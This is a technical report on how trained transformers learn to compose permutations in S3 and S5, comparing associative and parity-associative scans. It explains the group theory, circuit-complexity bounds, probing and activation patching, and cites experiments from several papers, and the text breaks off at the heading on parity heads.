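# Associative scans and parity-associative scans: how trained transformers compose permutations

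## Composing permutations, and how to look inside a model that does it

Permutation composition is the task of working out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. It is a small, exact case of state tracking, which means keeping track of a situation when told only what changes. Readers do this when they follow who is holding a letter in a story, and programmers do it when they follow the value of a variable. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, can learn permutation composition from examples. Working out which procedure they have learned is harder, because several quite different procedures give the same answers.

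In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to compose permutations and studied their internal computations. Some of the trained models use an associative scan, which multiplies neighbouring blocks of the sequence in a tree across the layers. The others use a parity-associative scan, which first computes whether the answer is an even or an odd permutation and then finds the rest with a similar tree. The evidence for both rests on a little group theory and two experimental methods, linear probing and activation patching.

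### Cups, permutations and groups

In a shell game, three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row. The operator swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, then those in positions 1 and 3. The row changes from ABC to BAC, then to BCA, then to ACB. A pea under cup A moves to position 2, then to position 3, then back to position 1. A spectator needs to follow only that cup, but the models in these experiments have to give the whole row after every move.

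A permutation is a rearrangement of this kind. Li and colleagues write it as a string of digits giving the destination of each object, so that 42315 sends the first object to the fourth position and the fourth object to the first, and leaves the others alone. The three moves of the shell game are 213, 132 and 321. The permutation at position t of a sequence is the action a_t. Carrying out several actions in a row amounts to a single permutation, their product, and the product of all actions so far is the state:

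s_t = a_0 a_1 ... a_t

Products here are read from left to right, so a_0 a_1 means applying a_0 first and then a_1. Mathematics textbooks often use the reverse order, but Li and colleagues chose this one to match the order in which a language model reads its input. In their example with five objects, the action 42315 turns ABCDE into DBCAE, and 12534 then turns that into DBAEC. The single permutation with the same effect is 32514.

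The permutations of n objects form a group, the symmetric group Sn. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule is associative, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. S3 has six members and S5 has 120. The word problem of a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its members, so the shell game is an instance of the word problem of S3.

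Associativity means that brackets make no difference, so (a_0 a_1) a_2 = a_0 (a_1 a_2). Someone who looked away during the first swap of the shell game can still combine the other two swaps into one permutation, 312, and apply it later to whatever row the first swap produced. But the order of the actions does matter. Starting from ABC, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

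Because every permutation has an inverse, no action erases the effect of an earlier one, so changing a_0 changes every state after it. If one of a hundred random actions in S5 is unknown, all 120 final states are equally likely, even when the other ninety-nine are known. Guessing from the last few actions is therefore no better than chance, which is not true of many natural language tasks.

One property of the answer is nevertheless cheap to compute. Any permutation is a series of two-object swaps, and although many different series produce the same permutation, their lengths are either all even or all odd. This is the permutation's parity, written ε, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. Parities add:

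ε(s_t) = ε(a_0) + ε(a_1) + ... + ε(a_t) mod 2

A state is odd if an odd number of the actions that produced it are odd, and even otherwise. The order of the actions does not matter. In the example with five objects, 42315 is odd because it is a single swap, and 12534 is even because it moves three objects in a cycle, which takes two swaps. Their product is therefore odd.

Half of the permutations in S5 are even. The product of two even permutations is even, so these 60 form a group, the alternating group A5. A5 is a *normal* subgroup of S5, which means that it divides S5 into equal-sized sets, here the even and the odd permutations, and that the set a product belongs to depends only on the sets its factors belong to. These sets are called quotient classes, and parity is the simplest example.

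### Six permutations as pairs of numbers

S3 is small enough to write out in full, using a notation that shows how parity and the remaining information interact. Let a be the swap of positions 2 and 3, and let b be the 3-cycle that moves the last cup to the front. Every member of S3 is then b^k a^e, where k is 0, 1 or 2 and e is 0 or 1. This means rotating k times, then swapping if e is 1.

| Pair (k, e) | Permutation | ABC becomes | Parity |
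|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 123 | ABC | even |
| (1, 0) | 231 | CAB | even |
| (2, 0) | 312 | BCA | even |
| (0, 1) | 132 | ACB | odd |
| (1, 1) | 321 | CBA | odd |
| (2, 1) | 213 | BAC | odd |

The number e is the parity. The number k is the parity complement: the information that, added to the parity, identifies the permutation.

Multiplying two pairs requires one fact, ab = b⁻¹a. Swapping and then rotating has the same effect as rotating backwards and then swapping. Whenever a swap moves past a rotation, in other words, the rotation changes direction. Hence

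(k1, e1)(k2, e2) = (k1 + (−1)^e1 · k2 mod 3, e1 + e2 mod 2)

For example, 321 followed by 213 is (1, 1)(2, 1). The rule gives k = 1 − 2 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and e = 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. The result is (2, 0), or 312. With cups, 321 turns ABC into CBA and 213 turns that into BCA, which matches the row for 312. Adding the two values of k and ignoring the sign would give (0, 0), the identity, which would leave the cups in their original order.

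The dependence runs in one direction. The new e needs nothing but the old values of e, while the new k needs to know e1. Applied to a whole sequence of pairs (k_i, e_i), the rule unrolls into two sums. Write E_i for the parity of the state after action i, with E_−1 = 0. Then

k of s_t = Σ (−1)^E_(i−1) · k_i mod 3, for i from 0 to t

A computer could solve S3 by finding all the running parities at once, giving each k_i its sign, and adding the signed values. None of these steps requires the previous state, however long the sequence is.

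### Why five objects make a standard test

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for S5, and circuit complexity gives good reasons to doubt that one exists. Circuit complexity measures how hard a problem is by the size and depth of the circuits that solve it. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and it corresponds to the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 is a class inside NC1. Its circuits have the same fixed depth for every input length, but their gates can take any number of inputs and include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count modulo 2 or modulo 3, so the two sums above put the word problem of S3 in TC0, as Li and colleagues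 also show.

S3 is solvable, but S5 is not. A group is solvable if repeatedly splitting off quotients leaves only commutative pieces, in which order does not matter. S3 splits into parity and the three rotations. S5 also splits into parity and a remainder, A5, but A5 is not commutative and cannot be split further because its only smaller normal subgroup is the identity. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is complete for NC1, meaning that it lies in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it. Those problems include evaluating a Boolean formula and simulating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

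Translations in the opposite direction show that more familiar tasks can involve composing permutations in S5. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use chess as an example. They put a rook and four queens side by side on the back rank and write each swap of two pieces as a fixed series of moves. Swapping the pieces on a8 and c8 takes twelve moves, including the white king's moves on White's turns. A program that reads moves as pairs of squares and always reports the correct board could therefore compose permutations of five objects. Even reporting only where one particular piece ends up would be enough.

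Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided that its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If the word problem for S5 lies outside TC0, no such transformer can solve it for sequences of every length. Merrill and colleagues tested this on A5 and, for comparison, on two solvable groups that also have 60 members, so that only the structure of the multiplication differed. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to compose the permutations, whereas a simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every token, learned to do so with a single layer.

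S5 lies outside TC0 only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, which is a conjecture. Merrill and colleagues describe it as widely held, and add that nobody has shown unconditionally that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. The conjecture still appears to be open. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) listed the separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits as a fundamental open problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results by an internal OpenAI model on the site of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, had 40 entries in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none is titled as a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ or coincide. On 24 November, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow discussed Anthropic's proof that two algebraic complexity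 classes differ. He judged that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1, though he does not name them.

Li and colleagues write that S5 belongs to NC1 and thus requires depth that grows with the logarithm of the length, which is a little too simple. Membership in NC1 shows that logarithmic depth is *enough*. Barrington's completeness result and the conjecture together imply that a transformer needs growing depth, but this argument does not apply to any one fixed length. A transformer whose depth grows logarithmically can handle S5, and the logarithm is small for a hundred actions. A block that doubles in length seven times covers 128 actions, and the default model in these experiments has twelve layers.

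### What a transformer holds at each position

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, and in the main experiments each action is one token. For every token, the model holds a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that initially encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to this vector, which is called the residual stream. This report uses Li and colleagues' notation, h_(t,l), for the vector at position t after layer l.

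Two components compute the updates. A small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. An attention head at position t assigns a weight to every position up to and including t, then passes a weighted average of the information at those positions to position t. The weights depend on the vectors, so a head can, for example, give more weight to odd permutations than to even ones. Each layer has several heads running in parallel.

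After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible output, then converts the logits into probabilities. The output at position t is the model's prediction of s_t. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this prediction can depend only on a_0 to a_t.

Information can therefore move between positions at most once per layer, though it can move any distance. If a model processed one action per layer, its twelve layers would handle only twelve of a hundred actions. Any mechanism that works on long sequences has to combine many actions in parallel, and the vectors h_(t,l) are the place to look for the partial results.

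### Probes and patches

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. It takes h_(t,l), computes a weighted sum of its entries for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest sum. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of probe for every layer, one to predict the state s_t and one to predict only its parity, and measured their accuracy on held-out sequences. Random guessing gets the state right one time in six on S3 and one in 120 on S5. A state probe that can use only the parity is right one time in three on S3.

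High probe accuracy shows that the vector contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that later layers use it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information encoded in another form. For example, if four states lie at the corners of a square, with the even ones at opposite corners, a linear classifier can tell all four apart, but no straight line separates the even pair from the odd pair. A state probe can therefore succeed where a parity probe fails, even though the state determines the parity.

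Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular internal vectors to produce its output. The experimenter runs the model on a clean sequence x and stores its vectors, then runs it on a corrupted sequence x′ and overwrites some of the vectors with the stored ones. If the output moves towards the clean answer, the overwritten vectors have a causal effect on it. In these experiments, x′ differs from x only in its first action, a_0. Because permutations have inverses, this change always alters the final state, and the experiment traces the influence of a_0 through the network.

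The score is the normalized logit difference. Let ŷ be the model's answer to the clean sequence and ŷ′ its answer to the corrupted one. For any run, the logit difference LD is log p(ŷ) − log p(ŷ′), which is positive when the model prefers the clean answer. Then

NLD = (LD(x′ with patch) − LD(x′)) / (LD(x) − LD(x′))

A score of 0 means the patch did not restore the clean answer at all, and a score of 1 means it restored the answer completely. Suppose LD is 10 on the clean run and −10 on the corrupted one. A patch that brings LD to 0 scores 0.5, and the model then assigns the two answers equal probability. An average of 0.5 over many pairs of sequences is harder to interpret, because every patch may have worked halfway, or half of them may have worked fully and the others not at all.

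Li and colleagues rely mainly on prefix patching, in which they replace the vectors at *all* positions up to a chosen one, at a single layer. If patching the first ten positions at layer 3 scores 1, all of a_0's influence on the final answer still passes through those positions at that layer. A score of 0 means that this influence has already moved to later positions, so repairing the first ten is too late to help. Repeating this for every layer and prefix length produces a map of how far information has travelled at each depth, which should differ between mechanisms.

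### The main experiment

For S3 and for S5, Li and colleagues generated one million unique sequences of 100 actions. They used 90 per cent for training and kept 10 per cent for analysis. The model had to predict the state at every position, and the training loss added up the errors over the whole sequence:

loss = −Σ log p(s_t | a_0 ... a_t), for t from 0 to 99

The input contains only actions, not previous states, whether correct or predicted by the model. The model therefore has to compute all hundred states in a single pass through its layers.

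Unless they state otherwise, Li and colleagues started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model already trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data, which took about 140,000 updates. They used the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 sequences. For models above 700 million parameters, they switched to bfloat16, a lower-precision number format.

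Memorizing whole sequences would help a model little on the held-out data, because even S3 allows more than 10⁷⁷ sequences of this length. But the 900,000 training sequences almost certainly contain every possible opening of six actions from S3 (46,656 of them) and of two actions from S5 (14,400). A lookup table could therefore give correct answers at the first few positions, but not at position 50.

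## How an associative scan multiplies longer and longer blocks of permutations

A twelve-layer model has to combine fifty-one actions to answer correctly at position 50. An associative scan does this by joining neighbouring blocks in pairs, so the blocks double in length with each layer.

### The update rule

Li and colleagues describe the scan as a rule that applies at every position and every layer. Before the first layer, position t holds only its own action. Layer l then multiplies the block at an earlier position by the block that position t already holds:

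h(t,0) = a_t

h(t,l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) h(t, l−1)

Layer 1 reads from one position back, layer 2 from two back, and layer 3 from four back. At layer 1, position 7 reads a_6 from position 6 and forms a_6 a_7. At layer 2, it reads a_4 a_5 from position 5 and forms a_4 a_5 a_6 a_7. At layer 3, it reads the product of the first four actions from position 3 and combines it with its own product to form the state s_7.

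After layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l actions up to and including its own, or of all of them if there are fewer. The fetched block ends just before the other begins, so the two blocks have no gap or overlap. The earlier block stays on the left to preserve the order of the actions, and the grouping doesn't affect the product because multiplying permutations is associative.

Most of these intermediate products describe changes to the row of cups rather than its state at any moment. For example, the product a_4 a_5 describes how the row changes between two moments in the game, whatever the row was before.

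Positions near the start run out of earlier actions before the last layer, and from then on they only have to keep their full state. Li and colleagues give the condition for continuing to multiply as l ≤ log(t+1), with the logarithm in base 2. This is correct when t+1 is a power of two, but otherwise it stops the scan one layer too early. Position 2 has three actions, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the condition allows only layer 1 and leaves the position with a_1 a_2. Position 99 would stop after six layers with the product of only the last 64 of its 100 actions.

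Rounding the logarithm up solves the problem by adding a seventh layer. In that layer, position 99 fetches from position 35, which already holds s_35, and combines that block of 36 actions with its own block of 64 to cover all 100.

### Eight actions in three layers

Take these eight actions from S3, written as pairs of rotation and parity:

(1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,0), (1,1)

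Multiplying the permutations in pairs gives the four blocks (1,1), (1,1), (2,0) and (0,1). The second block, for example, is the product (2,1)(1,0). Its first factor is odd, so the rotation in the second factor changes sign, and the result is (2 − 1, 1 + 0) = (1,1). Multiplying the four blocks in pairs gives (0,0) and (2,1), whose product is (2,1). This is the permutation 213, which leaves the cups in the order BAC.

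That tree produces only the last state, but the model has to output all eight. The scan therefore runs overlapping trees in parallel, one ending at each position. Bold entries in the table are finished states.

| Position | Action | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **(1,0)** | **(1,0)** | **(1,0)** | **(1,0)** |
| 1 | (0,1) | **(1,1)** | **(1,1)** | **(1,1)** |
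| 2 | (2,1) | (1,0) | **(2,0)** | **(2,0)** |
| 3 | (1,0) | (1,1) | **(0,0)** | **(0,0)** |
| 4 | (0,1) | (1,1) | (2,1) | **(0,1)** |
| 5 | (1,1) | (2,0) | (2,1) | **(2,0)** |
| 6 | (2,0) | (2,1) | (2,0) | **(1,0)** |
| 7 | (1,1) | (0,1) | (2,1) | **(2,1)** |

Multiplying the actions one by one gives the states (1,0), (1,1), (2,0), (0,0), (0,1), (2,0), (1,0) and (2,1), which is the last column read from top to bottom. This takes seven multiplications that must be done in order. The scan takes seventeen, but it finishes in three rounds.

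Multiplying a hundred actions one at a time takes 99 multiplications in 99 rounds, while an associative scan takes 573 multiplications in seven rounds. A transformer applies every layer to every position anyway, so the extra multiplications take no extra time.

Position 7 already holds (2,1) after layer 2 because the first four actions of this sequence cancel out, which makes the product of the last four equal to the product of all eight. With random actions from S3, the first four cancel out one time in six, so an unfinished block sometimes gives the right answer by chance.

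### Two rival methods

The most obvious alternative is to compose one action per layer. In this sequential method, position t keeps its own action until layer t, when it fetches s_(t−1) from the position to its left and multiplies it by a_t. The eighth state of the example would be ready after layer 7. A twelve-layer model would only get as far as position 12, which covers the first 13 of the 100 actions.

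For S3, there is also a parallel method whose depth does not depend on sequence length. It finds the running parities and adds up the signed rotations. Both steps amount to counting, which attention can do over any number of positions in one layer.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed that a single transformer layer can compute parity. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions, which yields the number of odd actions, and the feed-forward network converts that number into 0 or 1. The output has to switch a hundred times as the count rises from 0 to 100, and in this construction the number of hidden units grows with the length of the sequence. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in trained models, whose parity accuracy fell when the proportion of ones in the test sequences changed, as would be expected if the models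 had memorized which counts are odd and the new counts were rare in training.

They also proved, more broadly, that every solvable group, and many machines that are not groups, has a transformer solution whose depth does not grow with the length of the sequence. The depth does grow with the number of states n, roughly as n² log n. This "constant" depth can therefore be far more than twelve layers, although S3 needs very few.

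### What counting layers can and cannot settle

A scan for length 100 needs seven layers, so it fits in a twelve-layer model. If such a model reliably gives the right state at position 50 or 99, it is not using the sequential method.

The arithmetic does not prove that the model uses a scan that doubles the block length at each layer, because each layer might instead compose a whole chunk of actions, and nine per layer would be enough for a hundred. Liu and colleagues discuss such solutions and note that the network's width grows exponentially with the chunk length unless the network uses the structure of the problem. A table of all products of nine actions has about ten million entries for S3 and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for S5, so on S5, at least, the model could not have memorized chunks of this size.

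Smaller departures from doubling are much more plausible. If each layer joined three blocks instead of two, five layers would cover 243 actions. A multiplication might also take more than one layer. If every doubling took two layers, twelve layers would cover only 64 actions, so a twelve-layer model that handles a hundred actions by doubling must complete at least some doublings in a single layer.

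The parallel method also remains possible on S3, and the complexity argument does not rule out a shortcut on S5 at a fixed length such as 100. Researchers have to look at the partial results inside the model to tell which method it uses.

### Proofs that a transformer can run a scan

Hillis and Steele described the associative scan in 1986 as a way to compute running totals, or prefix sums, on massively parallel computers, and Blelloch wrote a standard account of prefix sums in 1990. The method works for any associative operation, including addition and permutation composition.

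Liu and colleagues brought the idea to transformers. They studied semiautomata, machines with a finite set of states in which each input symbol determines how the state changes. Their key step was to have the network represent these changes instead of the states. Each symbol defines a map from old states to new ones, and because composing maps is associative, a tree of compositions gives the state after each symbol. They proved that a transformer can simulate any semiautomaton on T symbols with depth proportional to log T. The network also stays reasonably narrow, with vectors that grow in proportion to the number of states and feed-forward layers that grow in proportion to its square.

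Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, note that that proof requires different weights for each input length, leaves out the residual connections, and relies on an unusual way of encoding positions. They proved a version without these simplifications for regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The word problem of any finite group can be expressed as a regular language. In their main theorem, a block of eight layers with fixed weights repeats ⌈log₂ n⌉ times on an input of length n, followed by nine more layers. If the weights may differ from layer to layer, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

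For a hundred actions, these formulas give 65 and 33 layers, far more than the seven of the idealized scan. Part of the difference arises because the network has to work out which positions take part in each round and erase old values from the residual stream before they interfere with new ones. For the first task, Merrill and Sabharwal built a seven-layer routine that divides whole numbers. The 33-layer figure is an upper bound from one construction, so it is not evidence that a twelve-layer model cannot run a scan.

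Merrill and Sabharwal state that 32 layers suffice for strings of length 107, but this follows from their formula only if the logarithm is left unrounded. With the logarithm rounded, as it is in the formula, 32 layers are guaranteed to suffice only up to length 64.

Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but neither proves that training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of length 100 from 19 semiautomata. For every semiautomaton, including those that generate A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. Groups in which order matters needed deeper networks, as the theory suggests. But training was unstable, and they explicitly did not claim that the networks had discovered the constructions in their proofs. They noted that their theorems describe several incompatible solutions, and left open which one a trained network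 uses on a group like S5.

### How far trained models get with more depth

If trained models run something like a scan, the sequence length they can handle should grow exponentially with the number of layers. Several research teams have measured this on A5, where parity doesn't help because every permutation is even.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers, all of width 512, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each depth they took the best run and recorded the last position at which it was at least 95 per cent accurate. Writing n for this position and d for the number of layers, they found that the results lie close to a line, with r² = 0.93:

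d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length required about five more layers. Width was a poor substitute for depth, since doubling the width of six-layer models added only about seven positions to the length.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, also of width 512. They measured the longest prefix on which accuracy was at least 90 per cent at every position. It was about 8 actions with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Longer full inputs did not change the limit for two or four layers. The eight-layer figure may understate what eight layers can handle, because it is close to 128, the longest input in their main comparison. At length 256, their training budget was too small even for easy groups.

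The table sets these results beside a scan that doubles once per layer. The last column follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line.

| Layers | One doubling per layer | He and colleagues | Merrill and Sabharwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 8 | |
| 4 | 16 | about 30 | |
| 6 | 64 | | 23 |
| 8 | 256 | about 110 | 31 |
| 12 | 4,096 | | 55 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | | 313 |

The shallow models of He and colleagues composed more actions than doubling allows. If each position drew on only one other position per layer, two layers could combine only four actions, and in A5 a model missing even one action can only guess the answer. To reach eight, these models must combine more than two blocks in at least one layer. This is possible in principle because each layer had eight attention heads, and each head can fetch a different block.

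The deeper models did worse than doubling allows, by amounts that differ between the two teams. At eight layers, one team's solvable length is more than three times the other's, although both used the same permutation group and width. The training lengths, training budgets and accuracy thresholds all differ, so the solvable length evidently depends on how a model is trained as well as on its depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's line would require 16 layers for a hundred actions, whereas Li and colleagues report success at that length on S5 with a twelve-layer model pretrained on text. The line also cannot hold for very shallow models, because it implies that a network with no layers could compose about ten permutations.

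The theory in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) is about state-space models, which process a sequence by updating a running state with a simple linear rule. The paper proves that log₂ T + 1 layers of a very restricted type are enough to solve any word problem up to length T, though the size of the state may grow exponentially with T. In the paper's experiments on A5, the longest sequences that transformers of one to eight layers could solve followed the trend of this formula.

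Two kinds of state-space model improved with depth only up to four or five layers. One of them solved sequences of length 35 with five layers and length 36 with eight. Heo and colleagues omitted from their plot any model with more than four layers that did not beat a shallower one, so the curve shows what depth can achieve when training goes well. They do not know why the deeper models are so hard to train.

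He and colleagues tried A4 × Z5, a solvable group of 60 members whose products can be computed in parallel at constant depth. If training found this method, the sequence length a model can handle would no longer depend on its depth. But their four-layer models got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128, the score of a model that computes the part of the product that does not depend on order and guesses the rest.

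In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found a similar result for S4, the group of 24 permutations of four objects, which is also solvable. After five million training updates, a transformer was still accurate on only the first nine actions. Their standard models have three or four layers, and doubling the block length three or four times would cover 8 or 16 actions. These small models did not learn the constant-depth solution, but S4 and A4 × Z5 are more complicated than S3, where the parallel method is simplest.

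The training target also matters. He and colleagues reached these lengths by training models to give the correct product at every position. When they trained only on the final product, the models stayed at chance on every group, even for eight elements of a commutative group. Li and colleagues also trained on every position, so their models could learn short prefixes first and build longer blocks from them.

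### What has to happen at one node

Each node of the tree is one position at one layer, where the transformer combines two blocks into one. The transformer needs several operations to do this, although the rule h(t,l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) h(t, l−1) writes it as a single product.

An attention head first has to attend to the right position, which at layer 4 is exactly eight places back. Attending seven places back would include one action twice, and attending nine places back would leave one out, either of which would make the product useless.

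The layer then adds the output of attention to the vector at position t, which already encodes the later block. If both blocks were encoded in the same directions, their sum would be the same in either order, whereas their product usually depends on the order. The head therefore has to write the earlier block into different directions, so that the feed-forward network can distinguish the first factor from the second.

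The feed-forward network has to multiply the permutations. The simplest way would be a lookup table with one hidden unit for each pair of permutations. S3 has 36 pairs, A5 has 3,600 and S5 has 14,400. Each layer of Pythia-160M has 3,072 hidden units, so the table would fit for S3 but not for A5 or S5.

Permutations can be composed more efficiently one object at a time. A permutation of five objects is a list of five destinations. To find where the product sends object 1, one looks up its destination in the first list, then looks up that position in the second. Doing this for all five objects involves 25 combinations of object and intermediate position, instead of 14,400 pairs of whole permutations. The feed-forward width in Liu and colleagues' theorem, which grows with the square of the number of states, reflects a similar reduction.

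Finally, the new product must replace the old block, which is still in the residual stream. The model must either erase the old value or ignore it in later layers. The layers of an ordinary transformer do not share weights, so each layer that doubles the block length must also learn multiplication separately.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues trace which positions and layers carry the partial products, but they do not examine how the model carries out each multiplication.

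### Circuits for a single product

Other researchers have reverse-engineered small networks that only multiply two elements of a group, and their findings suggest what a node in the scan might contain.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group, in such a way that multiplying the matrices gives the matrix of the product. For permutations the most familiar example is the permutation matrix M, which has a 1 in row i and column j if object i moves to position j, and zeros elsewhere. The networks in question learn more compact matrices, but the principle is the same. To multiply a and b, the network forms M(a)M(b) and compares the result with every candidate answer c:

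score(c) = trace( M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹ )

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here it is the number of objects that return to their starting places when a and b are followed by the inverse of c. If c is the correct product, every object returns to its starting place.

For example, 321 followed by 213 makes 312, so the candidate 312 scores 3. The three odd permutations score 1 each, and the other two even ones score 0. In S5, the correct answer scores 5 and no other scores more than 3. Matrix multiplication is the difficult part for the network because its hidden units can only add their inputs and apply a fixed function to the sum. Approximating the products therefore takes many units in combination.

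*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a different description of networks trained on S5 and S6. A coset is the set of elements obtained by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that send object 1 to position 3 form a coset. In this account, a hidden unit's response depends on which cosets its two inputs belong to and need not depend on anything else about them.

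In a simple version of such a unit, each position j has a different number x_j. The first permutation contributes +x_j, where j is the position to which it sends object 1. The second contributes −x_m, where m is the position whose occupant it moves to position 3. The contributions cancel exactly when j and m are the same, which is when the product sends object 1 to position 3. For 321 followed by 213, both j and m are 3, so the sum is zero. A nonzero sum is evidence against every answer that sends object 1 to position 3. With enough such units for different objects and positions, only the correct permutation has no evidence against it.

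The descriptions in terms of matrix entries and cosets are closely related. The entry in row 1 and column 3 of a permutation matrix is 1 exactly when the permutation sends object 1 to position 3, and the permutations that do this form a coset. A network that contains matrix entries will therefore often seem to contain coset membership, and vice versa.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) combined them in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. In their account, each hidden unit's input depends on a representation only through a small, finite set of vectors that the group permutes. Because the set is finite, the unit's input takes the same value across a whole coset. They tested the account by using it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of trained networks. This test is demanding because an explanation that misses an important part of the computation gives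 a weak bound or none.

None of these three papers studies a scan. Marchetti and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang and Li cite alongside the work on scans, likewise studied how two-layer networks acquire group representations. A node in the middle of a scan also has a harder task than these small networks, which multiply once, start from clean inputs and only need to give the right answer the highest score. The node starts from vectors that earlier layers computed, and it has to write its product in a form that the next layer can multiply again. In a scan over a hundred actions, a product formed at layer 1 goes through six more multiplications before it becomes part of the last state.

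## How the parity-associative scan splits a permutation into parity and the rest

A plain associative scan computes the parity of a state in the last multiplication, together with everything else about the permutation. The other group of models that Li and colleagues found compute the parity of every state within the first few layers and use a scan to find the rest of the permutation later.

Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to compose permutations with a parity-associative scan. Theorists had designed the plain associative scan before anyone looked for it in a trained transformer. The parity-associative scan, by contrast, is a description of what transformers learned in training, and one of its steps is still unexplained.

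### Two stores

Li and colleagues describe the vector at each position as two stores. The first, ε, holds the parity of the state. The second, κ, starts with the position's own action and ends with the parity complement of the state:

ε(t,0) = par(s_t)

κ(t,0) = a_t

ε(t,l) = ε(t,l−1)

κ(t,l) = comp( κ(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) κ(t, l−1) )

The first store stays the same once it is full. The second follows the plain scan's schedule, so it also takes seven rounds to cover a hundred actions. The operation comp takes two neighbouring blocks and returns the complement of their product. Li and colleagues call their sketch "deliberately vague" about this operation, because different training runs seem to represent the complement differently.

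The sketch fills the first store before layer 1, which is a simplification because a real model needs some layers to work out a parity. It also starts κ with a whole action, including its parity, although κ is supposed to hold only the complement. It matters whether the scan drops that parity or carries it along.

### Counting odd actions

Parity depends only on how many of the actions so far are odd. In the one-layer construction by Liu and colleagues, attention counts the odd actions and the feed-forward network reduces the count modulo 2. A hundred actions require roughly a hundred hidden units, far fewer than the 3,072 in each layer of Pythia-160M.

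In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot compute parity at every input length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a random n-bit input that would change the answer if flipped individually. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average is n. For a majority vote, which one layer can compute, the average grows only like √n, because a single flip matters only when the vote is almost tied. No one-layer transformer's average sensitivity can exceed √n by more than a power of log n, so every such transformer fails at parity once the input is long enough.

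Two layers can be enough, but the known two-layer constructions use features that ordinary transformers lack. One of them encodes each position as a fraction of the total length, which is unavailable to a model that reads from left to right. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length with ordinary softmax attention, even when each position can attend only to earlier ones. So "a few early layers" is a reasonable allowance for parity, at length 100 and in general.

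Counting is still hard to do with attention, because attention returns a weighted average instead of a sum. One odd action out of two gives an average of 1/2, and so do two odd actions out of four, but the state is odd in the first case and even in the second. So the model also needs some information about the length of the sequence.

Zhang and Li describe an extreme case in which the input repeats a single action. Their baseline transformers, like Pythia, use rotary position embeddings, which affect how strongly positions attend to each other but add nothing to the vectors themselves. Every position therefore holds the same vector, and since any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, the model must give the same answer at every position. For a repeated swap, the correct answer alternates between the swap and the identity, so the model must be wrong half the time. Zhang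 and Li checked all ordered pairs of actions in six models trained on two other groups. The models failed on every pair that repeated an action, except the repeated identity, and on no other pairs. This barely affects accuracy, because random sequences of any length almost never consist of one repeated action. But it means these models have to infer the count from contrasts between different actions.

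Another of their experiments bears on whether the model counts separately at each position or updates the parity from the previous position. In models trained on eleven groups, they replaced the vector at position 51, just before the last layer, with one from a sequence in a different quotient class. If later positions updated a stored class, their predictions should have shifted to match. Five positions later, the median share of predictions that had shifted was 0.06 per cent. This agrees with separate counting at every position, but the evidence is limited because in some models the replacement did not reliably change the prediction even at position 51, and a class stored across several positions would survive a change to one of them.

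### Parity heads

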